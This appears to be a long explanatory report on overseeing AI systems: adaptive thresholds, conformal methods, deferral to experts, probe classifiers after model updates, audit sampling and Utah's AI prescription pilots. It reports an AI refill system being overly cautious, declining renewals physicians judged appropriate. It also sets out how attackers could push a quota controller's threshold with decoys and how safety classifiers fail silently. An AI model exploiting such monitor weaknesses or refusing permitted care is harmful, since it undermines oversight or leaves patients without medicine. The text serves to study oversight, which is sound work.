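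Records of reviews can overstate or understate how often people check agents' code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by AI agents. Only about 30% of the pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person, though people may have read others without leaving a comment.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which individual reviewers became more lenient over time, approving more and commenting less. Reviewers can become more lenient even while the overall share of reviewed code rises, if enough new projects with stricter habits start using agents. Their leniency can also leave the human-reviewed share unchanged, since a pull request approved after a glance counts the same as one read line by line.

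## Thresholds that adjust themselves to hold a rate steady

The share of a coding agent's actions that people check depends on settings and habits that no one coordinates. An operator that has promised a particular share could instead have a program adjust the threshold after every case to keep the share on target. Such a program is easy to build and provably works on any traffic. But it holds only the share steady, so the protection the share is meant to provide can still collapse.

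### Holding a share without labels

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score is above the threshold. The simplest controller changes the threshold after each case:

new threshold = old threshold + step × (1 if flagged, otherwise 0, minus the target share)

With a target of 20% and a step of 0.1, a flag raises the threshold by 0.08 and an unflagged case lowers it by 0.02. The threshold therefore stays level only if the classifier flags one case in five. Here is an invented run of ten cases that starts from a threshold of 0.70:

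| Case | Score | Threshold | Flagged | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | no | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | yes | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | no | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.74 | no | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | yes | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.80 | no | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.78 | no | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.76 | no | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.74 | yes | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.82 | no | 0.80 |

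The classifier flagged three cases, or 30%. With a fixed threshold of 0.70 it would have flagged five.

To see how far the average can miss the target, add up all the changes to the threshold. The thresholds in between cancel out, which leaves

final threshold − initial threshold = step × (number flagged − target share × number of cases)

Dividing both sides by the step and the number of cases gives

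average flagged share − target share = (final threshold − initial threshold) / (step × number of cases)

In the run above, the right-hand side is (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.1 × 10), or 10 percentage points, which is exactly the miss.

The gap between the flagged share and the 20% target shrinks as cases accumulate, provided that the threshold stays bounded. It stays bounded here because the classifier flags nothing when the threshold is above 1, which lowers it, and flags everything when the threshold is below 0, which raises it. The initial and final thresholds therefore can't differ by more than 1.1, so after 10,000 cases the flagged share must be within 0.11 percentage points of 20%.

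*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves the same identity for a much wider family of methods. The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise, so the result holds even if an adversary chooses every request. The controller needs no labels because it uses only the classifier's flags.

An earlier paper, *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017), calculates the threshold from a statistical model of the data and the number of alerts the operator can handle. This limit holds on average, so the number of alerts on a given day can exceed it. If the number of alerts differs from the model's prediction, the operator learns that the model fits badly. The self-adjusting controller removes this warning because it returns the number of alerts to the target, whatever caused the difference.

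It also treats similar cases differently. In the run above, the classifier flagged a request with a score of 0.75 and, four cases later, let through one with a score of 0.78. A smaller step makes this rarer, but the controller then takes longer to respond to real changes.

### Holding an error rate with labels

If the operator learns which decisions were wrong, a nearly identical controller can hold an error rate steady instead of a share. Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed this method for forecasts in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It builds on conformal inference, which turns a model's prediction into a range that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. For example, if 90% of past forecasts were within 3 degrees of the actual temperature, a forecast of 20 degrees becomes a range of 17 to 23. The usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so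 it can fail when conditions change.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the error level used to build each range:

new level = old level + step × (target error rate − 1 if the range missed the truth, otherwise − 0)

A miss lowers the level, which widens the next range. A success raises it slightly, which narrows the next range. If the level falls below zero, the range includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the level has to rise again. The level therefore stays bounded, and the same cancellation as before shows that

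| average error rate − target | ≤ (the larger of the initial level and 1 minus the initial level, plus the step) / (step × number of cases)

This guarantee, like the share controller's, holds for any sequence of data. With a target and initial level of 10% and the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 181 divided by the number of cases. That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000, and the bound is uninformative for the first 181 cases.

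In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% correct ranges, and it performed well on all 12. Without the adjustment, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès also replayed the 2020 US presidential election in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone from east to west. The unadjusted ranges became much less reliable when the count moved to a new time zone, while the adjusted ones stayed correct close to 90% of the time.

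An operator could use the same rule to control recall. After each harmful request, the controller would lower the threshold if the classifier had missed the request and raise it slightly if the classifier had caught it. With a target miss rate of 10%, recall would settle at 90% in the long run, whatever the attackers did.

This promise depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. The controller must be able to flag every request, which is impossible if a fixed number of people have to review the flags. The operator must also find out about the harmful requests that the classifier missed. If the operator has labels only for flagged cases, every harmful request in the data is one the classifier caught. The controller then records no misses and keeps raising the threshold until the classifier flags almost nothing.

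### What the long-run average leaves out

A system that makes no mistakes for nine days and only mistakes on the tenth still meets the guarantee, because its error rate is 10%. In one of the stock tests, Gibbs and Candès measured forecast errors without adjusting for the stock's expected volatility. The share of correct ranges then swung much more widely around 90%, although the long-run guarantee still applied.

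The average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. A natural remedy is to run a separate controller for each group, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove similar guarantees for groups. They tested this on predictions of how long patients would stay in hospital, with corrections by ethnicity and marital status. But each group then needs its own labelled data. For a platform with only 200 labelled posts in Maltese, the formula above gives a bound of about 90 points, which is too loose to be useful.

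A company may care about errors only among the cases it acts on, such as the posts it removes. An ordinary controller could meet its target over all posts while erring far more often on the removed ones. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) adapts the method to control errors among the cases acted on.

Late labels also widen the bound. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each outcome arrives ten cases late, its version of the method behaves like ten separate controllers, each handling every tenth case. Each controller has a tenth of the evidence, so the bound is about ten times as wide. With a label delay of thirty days, each controller would update only once a month. At a step of 0.005, the bound would be too wide to rule anything out for the first fifteen years. A larger step would make the bound useful sooner, but the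 threshold would fluctuate more.

The effect of a delay depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If labels take thirty days to arrive and a fraud scheme lasts ten, the ratio is three, and the controller is mostly reacting to schemes that have ended. In their simulations, the ratio predicted performance well when errors faded steadily, but less well when conditions switched abruptly.

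A controller with a single threshold can also overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the system makes several predictions before it gets feedback on an update. Suppose labels arrive a week late and the controller lowers the threshold far enough on Monday. For the next week it still receives reports of misses from before Monday, so it keeps lowering the threshold further than it needs to.

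### Systems that decline to answer

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies these ideas to language models that can decline to answer. Its method, ExAUL, lets a model answer only if a confidence score is above a threshold. ExAUL learns from a thumbs up or down on each answer and is designed to keep the proportion of given answers that are wrong below a chosen level.

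Such feedback is scarce because questions the model declines get no rating. ExAUL therefore applies each rating to many possible thresholds at once. If the user rejects an answer that the model gave with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same mistake, so ExAUL lowers the chance of using any of them next time.

Lee and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 on 60,000 questions from two collections, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. A smaller AI model supplied the ratings. The target error rate was 10%, and the two kinds of question arrived in a constant mix:

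| Share of harder questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

The error rate within each collection hardly depended on the mix, at about 16–21% for the harder questions and 5–7% for the easier ones. The overall rate rose mainly because harder questions made up more of the mix. A controller with a 10% target should ideally have offset this. The 13.8% error rate is still within the margin that the proof allows after 60,000 questions, so the guarantee was correct but fairly loose. A user who asked only hard questions would have seen errors about twice as often as the target suggests.

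ExAUL did better in a simulated conversation about short texts, where its error rate was about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. Its error rate also stayed under a target of 20% when another AI model chose questions to make it fail. That adversary began by asking only difficult questions, which made ExAUL decline more often. An attacker who can't raise the error rate may therefore still make a system much less useful to everyone else.

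### Systems that pass cases to people

Instead of declining, a system can *defer*, or pass the case to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied how to defer when experts are busy. For each question, their system has a measure of how strongly a language model's repeated answers agree, but it has to learn how often the model is right at each level of agreement. It learns this only from deferred questions that an expert has already dealt with.

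The best policy balances the risk of a wrong answer against the expert time used and the delay to other questions. The main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. If experts dealt with every question immediately, deferring to them would lower the expected penalty whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. The experts in the experiments were slower, finishing a question in only 35% of rounds, so the cut-off was never above about 69%, and it fell further as the queue grew.

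Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, uses a pessimistic estimate for any level of agreement for which it has little evidence. It therefore defers more of those questions at first, which gets them labelled. A version that used plain averages could overestimate reliability after a few lucky answers, stop deferring similar questions, and never get the labels needed to correct the estimate. The fraud model has the same problem, because it never gets prompt labels for payments it scores low.

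A refined version of KL-PBD had the lowest excess cost in all six main tests, which used two small language models and three sets of questions. Its advantage was largest on medical exam questions, where agreement among a model's answers was a weak indicator of accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A method that assumed agreement reflected accuracy had 20 to 65 times the excess cost on these questions. However, the simulation assumes that the experts are always right.

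Real experts' accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. The share of healthy cases they correctly identified as healthy fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If a hospital had sent these radiologists a constant share of its cases all morning, the human-reviewed share would have stayed the same while the reviews got worse.

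Mou and colleagues' system decides whether to defer each case using a record of whether the expert was right on recent ones. It outperformed ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. The system gets new evidence about the expert only when it defers, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it may not detect that she has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a harder situation, in which experts also join and leave.

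*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that go to human reviewers. It chooses which cases to send according to how much work the reviewers have already done, since the hundredth review of the day may be worth less than the tenth.

### Quotas and fixed thresholds

Most of these methods require knowing when a decision was wrong. The share controller is appealing because it doesn't, and because a steady share makes staffing easy to plan. But it can let through the most harm when harm is increasing.

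Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests a day and has enough staff to review 2% of them. At a threshold of 0.80, its classifier flags 80% of harmful requests and 1.6% of harmless ones. At 0.90 it flags 60% and 0.2%, and at 0.78 it flags 82% and 1.96%. The table compares a 2% quota, once the controller has settled, with a threshold fixed at 0.80 and enough reviewers to check every flag:

| | Ordinary day | Surge | Quiet day |
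|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 3,000 | 50 |
| Quota: threshold | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Quota: reviews | 1,992 | 1,994 | 2,000 |
| Quota: harmful requests missed | 100 | 1,200 | 9 |
| Fixed threshold: reviews | 1,992 | 3,952 | 1,639 |
| Fixed threshold: harmful requests missed | 100 | 600 | 10 |

In the surge, the quota raises the threshold and lets through twice as many harmful requests as the fixed threshold does. As with the fraud investigators' fixed list, recall falls, from 80% to 60%, while alert precision rises, from 20% to 90%. On the quiet day, the quota lowers the threshold, and reviewers look at 2,000 requests to find 41 harmful ones. That is 361 more reviews than the fixed threshold would require, and they find one more harmful request.

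The change can happen quickly. With a step of 0.001, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90 after 100 flags more than the quota allows, by the identity from earlier. Attackers could exploit this by sending decoys that the classifier is sure to flag. About 100 in a row would raise the threshold by 0.1, and it would take at least 5,000 unflagged requests to bring it back down. In the meantime, the attackers could send their real requests. Limiting how much any one account can move the threshold would make this harder.

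A fixed threshold creates extra reviews during the surge, and someone has to do them. If the service could still review only 2,000 requests and picked them at random from the 3,952 flagged, it would catch about 1,200 harmful ones. The quota would catch 1,800 because it selects the requests with the highest scores. The quota is therefore better when the number of reviewers is fixed, and the underlying weakness is that staffing can't grow.

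A quota makes most sense where people's time is scarce, as with fraud investigators. It makes much less sense for a control like Fable's classifiers, which automatically send flagged requests to another model. Handling a surge of harmful requests this way needs no extra staff, so raising the threshold to keep the flagged share constant would weaken the protection for little reason.

Operators can also combine the two approaches. The service could let the threshold fall when reviewers have spare time but cap it at 0.80, and during a surge it could bring in extra staff or delay flagged requests. The human-reviewed share would then vary a lot, which is desirable when the amount of harm varies.

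### A classifier that fails with high confidence

All of this assumes that a high score still means a request is more likely to be harmful. That can stop being true when a classifier depends on another model's internal representations. Such a classifier is often very simple and takes little compute. It takes as input an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the other model computes from a text. The first stage of Fable's cybersecurity classifier similarly uses numbers from inside the main model, which change if the company updates that model.

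In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how a model update might affect such a classifier. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and computed embeddings with two Qwen language models. Each embedding was a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1. They trained a simple classifier on 7,000 of the comments. Then, without retraining it, they added artificial noise to the embeddings of 2,000 other comments to simulate an update.

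They measured the result by ROC-AUC, the measure used for the sepsis models, which here is the probability that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. With noise of size 0.02, ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. With noise below 0.01, it fell by less than five points. The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors came with a confidence above 80%. (Two of the paper's other figures, an accuracy of 51.7% and confident errors on 38.4% of all comments, imply a proportion of nearly 80%.) Confidence stayed relatively high because the noise pushes scores across the boundary between toxic and harmless without leaving them close to it. A company that monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

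### Artificial noise and real model updates

According to the published formula, the main type of noise at size 0.02 turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, far more than the 1 degree or so that the paper describes. The formula adds a random amount of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers separately, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. The classifier is therefore less fragile than the paper's figure makes it seem.

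Sahoo and colleagues also report that the classifier collapsed when they moved every embedding in the same direction by the same amount, which is hard to explain. Such a shift should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact, and ROC-AUC depends only on the order. Perhaps the code does something that isn't in the formula.

Tests on real updates are much more reassuring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −1.5 to +5.3 points.

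This is probably because a real update shifts the scores of similar texts in similar ways. If all the scores shift together, they keep their order, whereas independent noise shifts each score differently and scrambles the order. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently, and they list the size of changes in working systems as unknown.

They also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes it harder to build a safety classifier on top of it. However, they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-trained one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. When Tsatsos compared models of the same size, classifiers trained on the chat versions did slightly better than those trained on the base models in all four families.

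Some updates do more damage to a classifier than others. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) notes that switching to a model from another company, or one of a different size or design, typically requires fresh labels. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that classifiers moved between a base model and its further-trained version with little loss when they read the text itself, but worked only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. Neither the size of the change nor another company's experience is a reliable guide to the damage, so a company has to test its own classifier on labelled examples after each update.

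An update can make a threshold unsuitable even if it preserves the order of the scores. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's classifiers flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but 38–68% on the models trained on another model's reasoning. A share controller would help by raising the threshold until the flagged share returned to normal.

### A steady share during a complete failure

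The controller raises the threshold when the classifier flags too many requests and lowers it when the classifier flags too few, until the share is back on target. Unfortunately, it makes the same correction when the scores no longer rank requests in the right order. Its guarantee holds for any scores, including meaningless ones.

Suppose the classifier in the quota example fails completely on an ordinary day, so that its scores have nothing to do with harm. The controller still has it flag 2% of requests, but these are now effectively a random 2%. Recall and the false positive rate are both 2%, so the intervened-share identity gives

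0.5% × 2% + 99.5% × 2% = 2%

The classifier catches 10 of the 500 harmful requests instead of 400, but the share of requests it flags hardly changes. With a fixed threshold, that share would probably have changed when the scores did, and someone might have investigated.

The operator can watch the threshold, which the controller moves when scores generally rise or fall. A sudden jump on the day of a model update is a good reason to check. But a harmless shift in all the scores would also cause a jump, and a failure may not cause one. Solozobov points out that fraudsters can craft payments that leave the distribution of scores looking normal, in which case the controller would not move the threshold.

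If people review the flagged requests, they should notice quickly, because only about one in 200 would be harmful, compared with one in five before and one in 50 on a quiet day. But if the system blocks flagged requests or sends them to a weaker model, no person sees that nearly all of them are harmless. The first sign might be complaints from users, and the people whose harmful requests now get through have no reason to complain.

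## Checking samples of decisions that no one reviews

A threshold controller can hold the flagged share at 2% while the classifier misses almost every harmful request. People who review the flagged requests learn how many are false alarms, but the harmful requests the classifier missed are all among the unflagged ones, which nobody reviews. To estimate how many it missed, an operator must also have people check a random sample of unflagged requests.

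In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, a fall in recall from 90% to 50% looks the same to these reviewers as a fall in harmful requests from 5,000 a day to about 2,800. But about 0.26% of the unflagged requests are harmful after the attack, compared with 0.03% if harm has really fallen. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged requests would find about 26 harmful ones in the first case and three in the second. An audit of 500 would find about one in the first case and usually none in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the cases apart reliably. Random audits therefore need large samples when misses are rare.

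### How much a clean sample proves

Small audits often find no errors. If *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, an operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). That limit is about 1% for 300 cases and 6% for 50.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If the true error rate is *p*, then

chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − p)ⁿ

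Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true error rate were 1%, an audit of 300 cases would find no errors only 4.9% of the time. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 cases without an error support nearly the same limit whether they were drawn from ten thousand decisions or ten million. If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

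This assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, 300 cases with no errors found support an error rate under 2%. Paid testers who saw a dangerous command while using Anthropic's coding agent refused it 13.6% of the time. If auditors caught errors at that rate, the same 300 cases would only support an error rate under about 7%.

### Checking risky cases more often

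An operator usually has some idea of where the errors are, for example among requests that scored just below the threshold. Auditors can check more of those, as long as the operator corrects for the oversampling by weighting each checked case by one over its chance of selection, so that a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

Suppose a control lets through 10,000 decisions, and auditors have time to check 200:

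| | Risky-looking | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions let through | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Checked | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weight of each checked case | 10 | 90 | – |
| Errors found | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Estimated errors | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The estimated error rate is 1.7%. Without the weights it would be 9 out of 200, or 4.5%, which is far too high because half the sample came from the riskiest tenth of the decisions. If the control correctly flagged 330 other cases, the estimate implies that it caught 330 of about 500, a recall of 66%.

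A plain random sample of 200 would have found only three or four errors instead of nine, so the weighted sample gives the operator more examples to learn from, but in this case it doesn't give a more precise total. More than half of the estimate comes from one error found among the ordinary decisions. The estimate would have been 80 if the auditors had missed that error, and 260 if they had found a second one. Moving some of the checks back to ordinary decisions would make the estimate more precise.

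Weighting a sample can't correct for cases that had no chance of being checked, which includes every unflagged case if the operator checks only flagged ones. The operator also has to know each case's chance of being checked. This is easy when the operator sets the chances, but much harder when a fraud model's scores determine which payments get labels.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* outlines three stages over which physicians review less and less. The patient numbers below are Nolla's, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces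 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column applies the rule of three.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Error rate that a clean record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it | Under 3% |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Under 0.8%, from 400 cases |
| 3 | Everyone later | A physician reviews at least 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Under 6%, from 50 cases |

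(Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave a slightly different account of the second stage in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, as the *next* 500 or so patients.)

The first stage can find common problems. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 20, the mistake has an over 99% chance of coming up at least once in 100 patients. For a mistake that affects one patient in 500, the chance is 18%. The first stage also protects patients directly, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it.

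In the second stage, a mistake that affects one patient in 500 has a 55% chance of appearing in the reviewed sample. By the time a physician reviews the case, the patient may have used the wrong cream for a week, which is usually tolerable with acne but would not be with many other conditions. The physician also sees mainly what the AI collected, and so could easily miss a question that the AI failed to ask.

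The third stage is the weakest for detecting a gradual decline, especially when few people use the service. If Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month, physicians have to check 50. Suppose the error rate is normally 1% and the state investigates whenever a month's sample contains two or more errors. If the rate rose to 5%, the first month's sample would trigger an investigation 72% of the time, but so would 9% of samples from ordinary months. If Nolla issues only 100 prescriptions a month, a sample of ten with no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%. A fixed minimum number of checks would protect a small service better than a percentage does.

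The extra reviews of side effects and escalations help because they catch problems that patients notice. Fadul said that patients who don't get the results they want move on to a clinician. Patients who give up and delete the app are harder to find. A sample of prescriptions contains no refusals, so patients the AI wrongly turned away are also harder to find, unless Nolla counts refusals as escalations.

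### What would bring the physicians back

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The AI must also not have missed any "hard stops", the rules that make it block or hand over certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

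The agreement target is less demanding than it sounds because the first stage covers only 100 patients. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run still has a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Sustained agreement over "hundreds of cases", which the state's FAQ mentions, would be a better test.

Under the FAQ, a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event also requires Nolla to notify the state within 24 hours, stop issuing prescriptions without approval and return to 100% review. These are sudden events that somebody would notice. The FAQ sets no level of agreement that would trigger the same response, so if agreement fell gradually from 97% to 90% during the third stage, it would be up to officials to react. They would see the decline in the company's monthly and quarterly reports, and they can end the pilot at any time. The Utah Office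 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safeguards in its own proposal, and all parties must sign any change to that proposal.

A written rule for when to act on bad results would be better than leaving it to discretion. With 50 checks a month, a bad month will often be bad luck, and both the officials who approved a pilot and the company that wants to expand it have reasons to see it that way.

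Expansion would also require new evidence. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and 500 adult cases with no problems found would show very little about how well the AI does with teenagers.

### The earlier pilot of prescription renewals

Utah's first pilot of this kind, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out the original terms. Physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Monthly checks of 5–10% of renewals would follow. If the reviews found no errors, the first two groups would support upper limits on the error rate of 1.2% and 0.3%, so Doctronic's plan could detect rarer problems than Nolla's. But Doctronic's pilot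 covers about 190 drugs, some much riskier than acne cream.

The state later tightened this part, and each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. The earlier total of 250 averaged little more than one prescription per drug, so a clean record could have hidden a serious problem with any one of them. The state also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches).

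Doctronic's agreement lists what the company has to measure, including how often its AI agrees with physicians, but sets no minimum and has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. The pilot of a third company, Legion Health, does set minimums, which TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports as more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

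Whether a system meets such a target can depend on how the company counts. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first did not approve, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. A second review limited to unapproved cases could raise the figure but not lower it.

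Doctronic's AI would fail Nolla's 95% target by the first count, but would pass it by the second and fail only Legion's. A third count would include the AI's decisions *not* to renew. Physicians agreed with only 69% of those and considered the rest too cautious. Agreement across both kinds of decision was about 85%. Excess caution is the safer kind of mistake, though patients who run out of medicine can be harmed too.

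These figures came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and the disagreements generally involved mild risk. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that a 99% target may be unrealistic except in very simple cases, because two careful physicians might not agree that often.

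In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a good reason in the first phase, but it won't apply later. It is also unclear how much review the second phase will have. The agreement requires physicians to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. If physicians checked 100 cases and found no errors, the result would support an error rate under 3%, compared with under 0.3% if they checked 1,000 and found none.

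### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

An operator who samples decisions all year will want to look at the results regularly. Standard statistical tests don't allow for this. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, but that applies to one test. Over 52 independent weekly tests,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

and the operator should expect two or three false alarms a year. If each one sends a system back to full human review, staff will soon want to ignore them.

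The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the weeks and test at about the 0.1% level each week. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm under 5%, but an alarm then requires very strong evidence from a single week, and evidence from several slightly bad weeks can't be combined. The operator also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

An *evidence process* solves both problems. It is a running number that starts at 1, never falls below zero and doesn't grow on average if nothing is wrong. The operator updates it after every audited case and raises an alarm if it reaches 20.

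The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a number has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 if nothing is wrong. More generally, *Ville's inequality* states that

chance of ever reaching 1/α ≤ α

The number is like a gambler's money in a game with no advantage to the gambler. If the gambler could turn $1 into $20 more than 5% of the time, quitting at $20 would give an average of more than $1, which is impossible in such a game. The operator can therefore check the number after every case, stop at any time, or carry on for another year, and the 5% limit still holds.

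Suppose that an operator has promised an error rate of at most 1% and wants to know if it has risen to about 5%. An error is five times as likely at a 5% error rate as at 1%, so each error multiplies the evidence by 5. A correct decision is slightly less likely (95% instead of 99%), so each one multiplies the evidence by 0.96. At an error rate of exactly 1%, these cancel out on average:

1% × 5 + 99% × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1

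If auditors check 50 cases a week and find one error in the first week, two in the second and three in the third, the evidence would be 0.66 after the first week, 2.3 after the second and 41 after the third. The alarm would go off in the third week. If the true error rate is 5% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 75 cases on average, or a week and a half.

However, this version reacts slowly if the error rate rises late. Ten weeks without errors shrink the evidence to about a billionth of its starting value. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, the evidence needs about 570 more cases, or more than 11 weeks, to reach 20. To shorten the delay, the operator can split the starting amount into 52 equal parts and start updating one part each week. The total still obeys Ville's inequality. A part started in the week of the jump has to grow 1,040-fold for the total to reach 20, which takes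 about 170 cases, or three and a half weeks.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, compares an always-valid monitor with ordinary weekly tests in a simulation. A customer service chatbot makes things up in 28% of conversations, and the operator wants an alarm if the rate exceeds 30%. Every week for 50 weeks, an AI model judges 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. The rate never changes in the first simulation, yet the weekly tests raised four false alarms. The always-valid monitor raised none. It is only one simulated run, and the monitor's settings allowed up to a 30% chance of a false alarm, much more than the usual 5%.

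### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

People are slow and expensive, while an AI model can judge every case cheaply but makes mistakes of its own. *Prediction-powered monitoring* uses both. The AI judges all the cases, people label a random few, and the difference between the two on those few corrects the AI's total:

estimate = AI's rate on all cases + (human rate − AI's rate) on the cases people checked

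Suppose the AI judge finds made-up statements in 38 of 100 conversations. People check 20 of the 100. The judge marked eight of those 20, but people mark only six, so the judge overstates the rate by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 38% − 10%, or 28%.

The correction works however biased the judge is, as long as people choose the cases at random and label them correctly. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is useful in a system that changes, because the judge can get worse too, and new human labels will reveal the decline.

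The judge helps more when its verdicts track the human labels more closely. In glide's simulation, the judge overstates the rate by 10 points and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with the human labels. By the formula above, the 20 human labels are then about as informative as 28 without the judge. If the judge had the right average and a correlation of 0.95, they would be about as informative as 70.

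The second simulation tested whether the monitor detects a real change. The chatbot's rate stayed at 28% for 15 weeks, then climbed to 63% over the next 30. Ordinary weekly tests raised their first alarm in week 10, before anything had changed. The always-valid monitor, which uses the corrected estimates, raised its alarm in week 38. That alarm was correct but very late, since the true rate had passed 30% in week 18 and was about 55% by week 38.

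The delay occurs mainly because the monitor tracks the average since the start, and the 15 good weeks keep that average low. Even at the end, the running average was 44%, while the current rate was 63%. An operator who cares more about the current rate than the average over the whole period should restart the monitor regularly or use staggered starts like those above, which require some extra evidence. Otherwise a system with a long good record could get much worse before the alarm goes off.

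The method is also much less useful for rare harm. When 28% of conversations are affected, a sample of 20 human labels will include about five or six of them. If only 0.05% of unflagged requests are harmful, 20 labels will almost never include one, and the correction cannot account for the harmful requests that the judge misses. The operator can have people label a larger share of the cases that the judge rates as suspicious, and weight the labels to adjust for this, but people must still check some of the other cases.

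### When the reviewers change their standard

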